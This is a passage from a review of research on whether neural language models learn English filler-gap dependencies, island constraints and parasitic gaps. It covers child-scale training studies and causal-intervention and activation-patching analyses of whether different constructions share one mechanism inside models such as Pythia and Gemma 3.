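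The low scores on parasitic gaps may partly come from something the models had learned correctly. In 2018, Wilcox and colleagues counted it as a success that LSTMs expect only one gap per filler, but that expectation is wrong for parasitic gaps, where one filler has two gaps. It would explain a score near 50 percent on the comparison with no filler, but the score was 14.4 percent, which means that the filler usually made the second gap *less* likely.

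I think Lan and colleagues have shown that models trained on a realistic amount of text did not learn the whole pattern. The claim that the text contains too little evidence to learn it has much less support. The added sentences show that the Transformer can learn the pattern from direct examples, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a better learner might find indirect evidence in the original text. They also trained the model only once on the enlarged text.

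### Replies with child-scale text

Wilcox is also a coauthor of the study by Yang and colleagues, which answers part of this objection. Besides the yes-no questions, their child-scale models had to choose between pairs such as "What did Ruth who helped the girl like __?" and the ungrammatical "What did Ruth who helped __ like the girl?" Their scores on islands, in percent, were:

| Model | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million |
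| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 81.5 |
| LSTM | 74.7 | 79.0 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Counting model | 58.3 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.9 |

The networks clearly learned more about islands than the counting model did, even from 10 million words. The hardest islands for Transformers were relative clauses, which modify the subject in the example. Yang and colleagues removed direct evidence for the tested constructions from all but the largest of these training sets, but this matters less for islands than for questions, because no grammatical sentence is direct evidence that a gap is forbidden.

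These results don't settle the dispute, because the study doesn't include parasitic gaps or across-the-board movement. Yang and colleagues also agree with the other side that the models learn less efficiently than children, who are sensitive to some islands by about age three. They tried adding biases to a Transformer by training it on nested brackets first, guiding its attention with syntax trees, and making it favor recent words early in training. These changes improved its general grammar but didn't consistently improve its performance on the disputed constructions.

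A useful bias might concern verbs rather than islands. The University of Maryland's *Laurel in Language with Jeff and Naomi* (2026) summarizes a computational study by Laurel Perkins, Naomi Feldman and Jeff Lidz. Their learner already expects verbs to have certain arguments, and when one is missing, it treats the empty position as a possible gap. This assumes much less than innate knowledge of islands, but more than a standard language model starts with.

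Islands are also less absolute than the test sentences make them seem. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) describes them as a matter of degree and reports that Transformers learn these differences in degree. It notes that a gap in one of two joined verb phrases is sometimes acceptable, depending on what the phrases mean.

### From one construction to another

All these tests leave open whether a model has one rule for gaps or a separate pattern for each construction. With a single rule, it should be able to learn about gaps from one construction and apply this to another, much as a general rule for noun phrases would extend from objects to subjects. Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, tested this with four constructions:

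| Construction | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Wh-movement | I know what Mary bought __ today. |
| Clefting | It is these snacks that Mary bought __ today. |
| Topicalization | These snacks, Mary bought __ today. |
| Tough-movement | These snacks are tough to buy __ here. |

They used the smaller LSTM from 2018, which had learned the basic dependency in every construction except topicalization. They then trained it again on the same roughly three million Wikipedia sentences plus 864 generated sentences for clefting. Half were clefts, and half were similar sentences without a filler or gap, such as "It is apparent that Mary bought cheese today". The test sentences used different words.

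The added sentences did not help with topicalization, and they hardly affected the other constructions. Howitt and colleagues report the interaction as a regression coefficient. With its sign reversed so that higher is better, it went from 0.91 to 0.95 for wh-movement and stayed at 1.9 for tough-movement. It rose only from 0.95 to 1.02 for clefting, the construction the model was trained on, so there was little improvement to transfer.

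Results on islands changed more, but not consistently. The test sentences put the gap in a relative clause, as in the ungrammatical "It is these snacks that Mary bought the bag that held __ last week". For clefts, the original model passed the usual combined test of islands even though its filled-gap effect went in the wrong direction, because the unlicensed-gap effect masked the error. The new training reduced this error but did not remove it. For wh-movement, the model correctly stopped linking the filler to a gap inside the island, but the test set was small. For tough-movement, the model got worse and expected a gap inside the island about as much as in a simple sentence.

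Howitt and colleagues suspect that superficial similarities between clefts and tough-movement caused this decline. They conclude that the model learns each construction separately and has no shared rule. An earlier study they cite, by Ozaki and others, found that models do better on more frequent constructions, which supports this conclusion.

A second experiment added 864 sentences for topicalization instead. The model learned that a gap is more likely after a filler, but it still gave "the cheese" a higher probability in "The snacks, Mary bought the cheese last week" than in "In fact, Mary bought the cheese last week". The word "snacks" may make another word for food more likely, so the error may not be purely about gaps. If direct examples of topicalization weren't enough, it is unsurprising that clefts weren't either.

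The original model provides stronger evidence against a shared rule than the added sentences do. It had learned from Wikipedia to expect gaps after "what", but it did not extend this to topicalization. However, "what" signals a gap, while "These snacks," could begin many kinds of sentence, so a model could have a general rule for gaps and still fail to recognize the filler. Behavior alone can't distinguish these explanations, but *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) finds evidence of a shared mechanism in models' internal activations.

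### Smaller training sets and larger models

Chang, Huang and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2025), gave similar tests to four GPT-2 models trained on child-oriented text. Two were basic models, one trained on 10 million tokens and the other on 100 million. The other two had done well in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much text as a child encounters. The models only partly learned filler-gap dependencies, and often failed to generalize across four constructions or to respect islands. According to Yang and colleagues, the models did not learn the islands formed by embedded questions and adverbial clauses. These islands were easier than relative clauses in Yang and colleagues' own tests, but Chang and colleagues used a stricter criterion.

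More training text helps a great deal with islands in wh-questions. GPT-2 chose the right sentence in 95.1 percent of Yang and colleagues' pairs, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90 percent on each type of island. But on Howitt and colleagues' four constructions, GPT-2 showed largely the same pattern as the LSTM, including the weaknesses. High scores on wh-questions therefore don't show that a model handles gaps equally well in other constructions. The largest models that Lan and colleagues tested, GPT-3 and GPT-j, are much less capable than those of 2026, so their errors on parasitic gaps are weak evidence about current models.

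## Whether filler-gap constructions share one mechanism inside the model

Howitt and colleagues concluded from a model's predictions that it had no shared rule for gaps, but it might have had one and failed to detect some of the fillers. Conversely, a model with a separate pattern for each construction could pass a test on all of them with the same answers as a model with one shared rule.

Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020) looked for a shared mechanism using priming, which tests whether exposure to one construction makes another more predictable. In their recurrent networks, different constructions seemed to share a general representation of the existence of a filler-gap dependency, but not of any of the grammatical constraints tested. Later studies use causal interventions on the model's activations.

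### Swapping one value between two sentences

A Transformer represents each word by a vector, which every layer updates. Distributed alignment search is a method that looks for one direction in this vector space that controls whether the model expects a gap. It uses pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible:

```
Embedded question
  No gap:  I know that the man liked    →  him
  Gap:     I know who the man liked     →  .

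Relative clause
  No gap:  The boy and the man liked    →  him
  Gap:     The boy who the man liked    →  was
```

The word after the arrow is a suitable continuation. A swap on the embedded questions works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a word, such as "liked".
2. Run the model on the sentence with the gap and store its vector for that word, s.
3. Run the model on the sentence without the gap. When it reaches the same point, replace its vector b with b + (s·a − b·a)a, where a is a direction of length 1.
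4. Adjust a over many such pairs until the model continues "I know that the man liked" with a period. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The products s·a and b·a measure how far s and b extend along a. For example, in two dimensions, let a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (1, 2) and s = (4, 3). Then b·a is 2.2 and s·a is 4.8, so the swap adds 2.6 × a to b and produces (2.56, 4.08). The new vector has the same component along a as s and is otherwise identical to b.

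To test for transfer, the researcher applies the same direction to the relative clause, taking s from "The boy who the man liked" and b from "The boy and the man liked". The direction has transferred if the model's prediction shifts from "him" toward "was". A direction that only made periods more likely would fail this test, because a period is not the right continuation here.

The usual score compares the odds of the two words before and after the swap:

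score = ln [ P(him) / P(was) before × P(was) / P(him) after ]

If "him" is 20 times as likely as "was" before the swap and "was" is 5 times as likely as "him" afterwards, the score is ln(20 × 5), or about 4.6. A swap with no effect scores zero. One weakness is that the score also rises if the swap makes "him" less likely without making "was" more likely.

### Seven constructions in the Pythia models

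In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald applied this method to three Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were similar for all three sizes. The table lists the constructions, with their frequency in a sample of 16,622 sentences from the web:

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Frequency |
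| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
| Embedded question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him | 308 (both kinds) |
| Embedded question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him | |
| Main-clause question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him | 82 |
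| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy | 6 |

Every gap is a direct object, and the relative clauses all modify the subject of the main clause. SLOG withholds this combination, but ordinary text contains many examples of it.

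The experiment had two controls that did not involve a filler-gap dependency. One tested subject-verb agreement, and in the other, the verb alone determined whether an object should follow, as with "ran" and "liked". The second control is important because it has the same output words as the filler-gap constructions, a period and "him". In single-clause sentences, directions learned on filler-gap constructions transferred significantly better to other filler-gap constructions than to either control, at every word position.

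Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald also tested whether transfer depends on animacy, that is, on whether the filler is a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Their regression for the smallest model implies these average scores:

| Tested on | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construction in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Construction in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
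| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, a new construction lowers the score by less than a point, which is not significant. Changing "who" to "what" lowers it by more than four points, even within the same construction. This is odd if the direction represents a general rule, because the usual grammatical account of gaps treats people and things alike. However, some of the drop may occur because the expected output also changes, from "him" to "it".

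Transfer also depended on frequency. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer from others, and frequent ones to provide somewhat more. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald suggest that pseudo-clefts are too rare in the training data for a model to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it relies on the one for questions. But topicalization received little transfer even though it is rare, and relative clauses provided little even though they are the most frequent construction.

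Similarity between constructions may explain both exceptions. When two constructions had the same type of filler, such as a question word, the transfer score was about two points higher at the word "the", but there was no significant effect at the noun or the verb. Transfer was also stronger at every position when both constructions were inside the same kind of phrase. However, topicalization is the only one of the seven constructions with a full phrase as its filler, and relative clauses are the only ones inside a noun phrase. With so few constructions, the effects of these properties can't be separated from those of other peculiarities of topicalization and relative clauses.

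Directions learned on single-clause sentences transferred poorly to two-clause sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", before anything in the sentence shows that a second clause will follow. The effect then dropped sharply at "said" but recovered by "liked", where it was clearly above the controls. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald conclude that the models use different mechanisms in main and embedded clauses. Another possibility is that the model has to keep the filler available at "said" but use it at "liked", so a direction learned where a gap is imminent would not work at the words in between.

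### Individual attention heads

The vector for a word is the sum of contributions from many components, so two constructions could have similar vectors even if different components produced them. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, looked for the components themselves using activation patching, which replaces the whole output of one component with its output from the paired sentence. This method involves no learned direction, so it cannot overfit to training sentences.

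They tested the same seven constructions with a more varied vocabulary on three Pythia and two Gemma 3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For comparison, they also tested a task that requires factual knowledge (continuing "Paris is the capital of" with "France") and eight constructions that allow words like "any", such as sentences beginning with "No".

In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, the same few attention heads had the largest effect on the prediction after the verb in all seven filler-gap constructions. Two heads in layer 7 and one in layer 9, counting from zero, were the most important. The early layers process the filler, these heads pass information about it to the verb, and later layers turn that information into a prediction. The same heads were also important in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. In the other models, the constructions also shared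 a few important heads, though in different layers.

The factual task showed a different pattern, and the constructions with "any" did not all depend on the same components. So the method does not always find a shared mechanism. But the comparison relies on plots of the scores, without a statistical measure of how similar two constructions are.

Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP's minimal pairs. Larger factors improved accuracy on most of the filler-gap tests where it was not already near the maximum. The improved tests included some with gaps in subject position and after prepositions, although the researchers had identified the heads using only object gaps.

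Accuracy also improved noticeably in several other categories, including islands and center embedding. Subject-verb agreement improved only when a prepositional phrase or relative clause separated the subject from its verb. The heads may therefore connect related words across intervening material in general. If so, the constructions share a mechanism broader than a rule for gaps.

A similar experiment with Gemma 3 used HANS, which tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another without relying on shared words. Amplifying the relevant heads by half raised accuracy from 52.3 to 54.9 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the model still performed poorly on a task that requires working out who did what.

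Kumon and Yanaka also compared activation patching with learned directions. Patching gave much the same results as before on test sentences with new words and templates, but the learned directions did not generalize to them. This failure weakens the evidence from Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, whose training and test sentences came from the same templates. It does not overturn their main conclusion, since patching also showed a shared mechanism.

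### A model trained on child-scale text

The Pythia models learned from far more text than any child hears. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, therefore studied a small model with the design of GPT-2, trained on the BabyLM corpus of about 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by the age of 12. They examined 19 saved versions of this one model, from 1 million to 100 million tokens of training. At each stage, they learned directions for main-clause questions and topicalization, and tested each direction on both constructions. After 100 million tokens, the average scores were:

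| Direction learned on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The transfer both ways suggests that the constructions share part of their representation, but each direction worked best on its own construction. Matching animacy also helped, by 0.67 points on average. Desai and Nair had expected more transfer from the common construction to the rare one, but found the opposite. Their appendix is inconsistent about whether this difference persists with further training.

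The effects developed slowly. For questions, the score was about 0.8 after 1 million tokens and about 3 after 10 million, and it passed 8 only after about 50 million. Ten million tokens is roughly the input of a child between two and five, but Desai and Nair cite evidence that children are sensitive to filler-gap dependencies by 18 months. They conclude that the model needs far more input than children, and that children need biases specific to language.

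The comparison with children is looser than this conclusion suggests. Desai and Nair treat scores above 8 as strong, based on results from the Pythia models, but a score of 3 already means a twentyfold change in the odds. The infant studies measured behavior, mostly with questions and relative clauses, so they don't show that an 18-month-old has a representation that also covers topicalization. The model may well learn more slowly than children, but these scores cannot show by how much.

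The evidence for a shared mechanism is also incomplete because the study had no control construction without a filler. Both questions and topicalized sentences end in punctuation right after the verb, so a direction that made the end of a sentence more likely could transfer between them without representing a filler. Desai and Nair partly acknowledge this when they name punctuation as a possible confound.

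### Whether a successful swap shows a general rule

A learned direction can change a model's output in a way the model never uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens. Suppose one dimension of the vector differs between sentences with and without a filler but has no effect on the output. A second dimension is the same in both but would affect the output if it changed. Training can find a direction halfway between the two dimensions. If the sentences differ by 4 along the first dimension, swapping their values along this direction changes each dimension by 2. The second dimension now has a value it doesn't normally take, and the prediction changes.

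Activation patching avoids this problem because it inserts only outputs that the component actually produces. Learned directions need controls. In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald learned a second direction from the same sentence pairs with the two continuations reversed, and subtracted its score from the first direction's. If training could force any output, the two directions would work equally well and the difference would be zero.

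In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) learned directions on embedded questions in one language and tested them in six others, using four models with up to 3.4 billion parameters. The directions transferred significantly better between languages than to the controls, which were other grammatical phenomena and unrelated output words such as "dog" and "give".

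When Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues replaced the original continuations with other grammatical ones, such as a comma in place of the period, the directions still transferred significantly better than they did to other grammatical phenomena. But for filler-gap dependencies, the advantage over unrelated output words was mostly not significant. They attribute this partly to the small number of languages and to how they normalized the scores. The result still leaves some doubt about how much the learned directions depend on particular output words. They also note that the method does not reveal the complete mechanism.

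Even a swap that passes every control shows less than SLOG requires. If the model continues "The boy and the man liked" with "was", the swap has made it predict a gap. This doesn't show that the model connects the gap to the boy, or that it could write a formula in which the man likes the boy. The model could use the same signal for a missing object in two constructions but determine which phrase fills the gap differently in each.

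### Whether a shared mechanism predicts success on new combinations

*Causal Drawbridges* comes closest to testing whether a shared mechanism predicts behavior. Boguraev and Mahowald learned directions on simple questions like "I saw what she got" and tested them on 33 kinds of sentence with two joined verb phrases. Some of these allow a gap, as in "I know what she looked down and saw", while others mostly do not, as in "I know what she drank whiskey and played". In three small models, swapping activations along the learned directions worked better on sentences where the model predicted a gap more strongly.

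They conclude that the models use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism for these sentences, but that something blocks it in the unacceptable ones. A model can therefore have a shared mechanism and not apply it to a particular structure. However, the correlation is partly guaranteed, because if a model assigns a low probability to a gap after "what she drank whiskey and played", its activations for that sentence contain little information about a gap to transfer.

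None of these studies shows that a shared mechanism lets a model handle a construction it has never seen. The models' training text was not filtered to exclude any of the constructions, so the models may have learned each one from examples before the mechanisms became shared. The training history of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model gives this account some support. Kumon and Yanaka found that the mechanism for embedded questions was close to its final strength after 4,000 training steps, while the one for pseudo-clefts was still below its final strength after 10,000. Both eventually depended on the same heads. If learning embedded questions had been enough for the model to handle pseudo-clefts, the two mechanisms should have developed together, unless the model was slow to recognize the filler in pseudo-clefts.

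A direct test would be to train models on text without one construction, as Patil did with relative clauses on subjects, then learn a direction from the remaining constructions and apply it to the missing one. If models with stronger transfer also scored higher on the missing construction, the shared mechanism would help predict generalization. The study would need several models, because a single model could have both strong transfer and high accuracy by coincidence. It would also need to test interpretation separately, because a model that predicts a gap in the right place may still assign the filler the wrong role.
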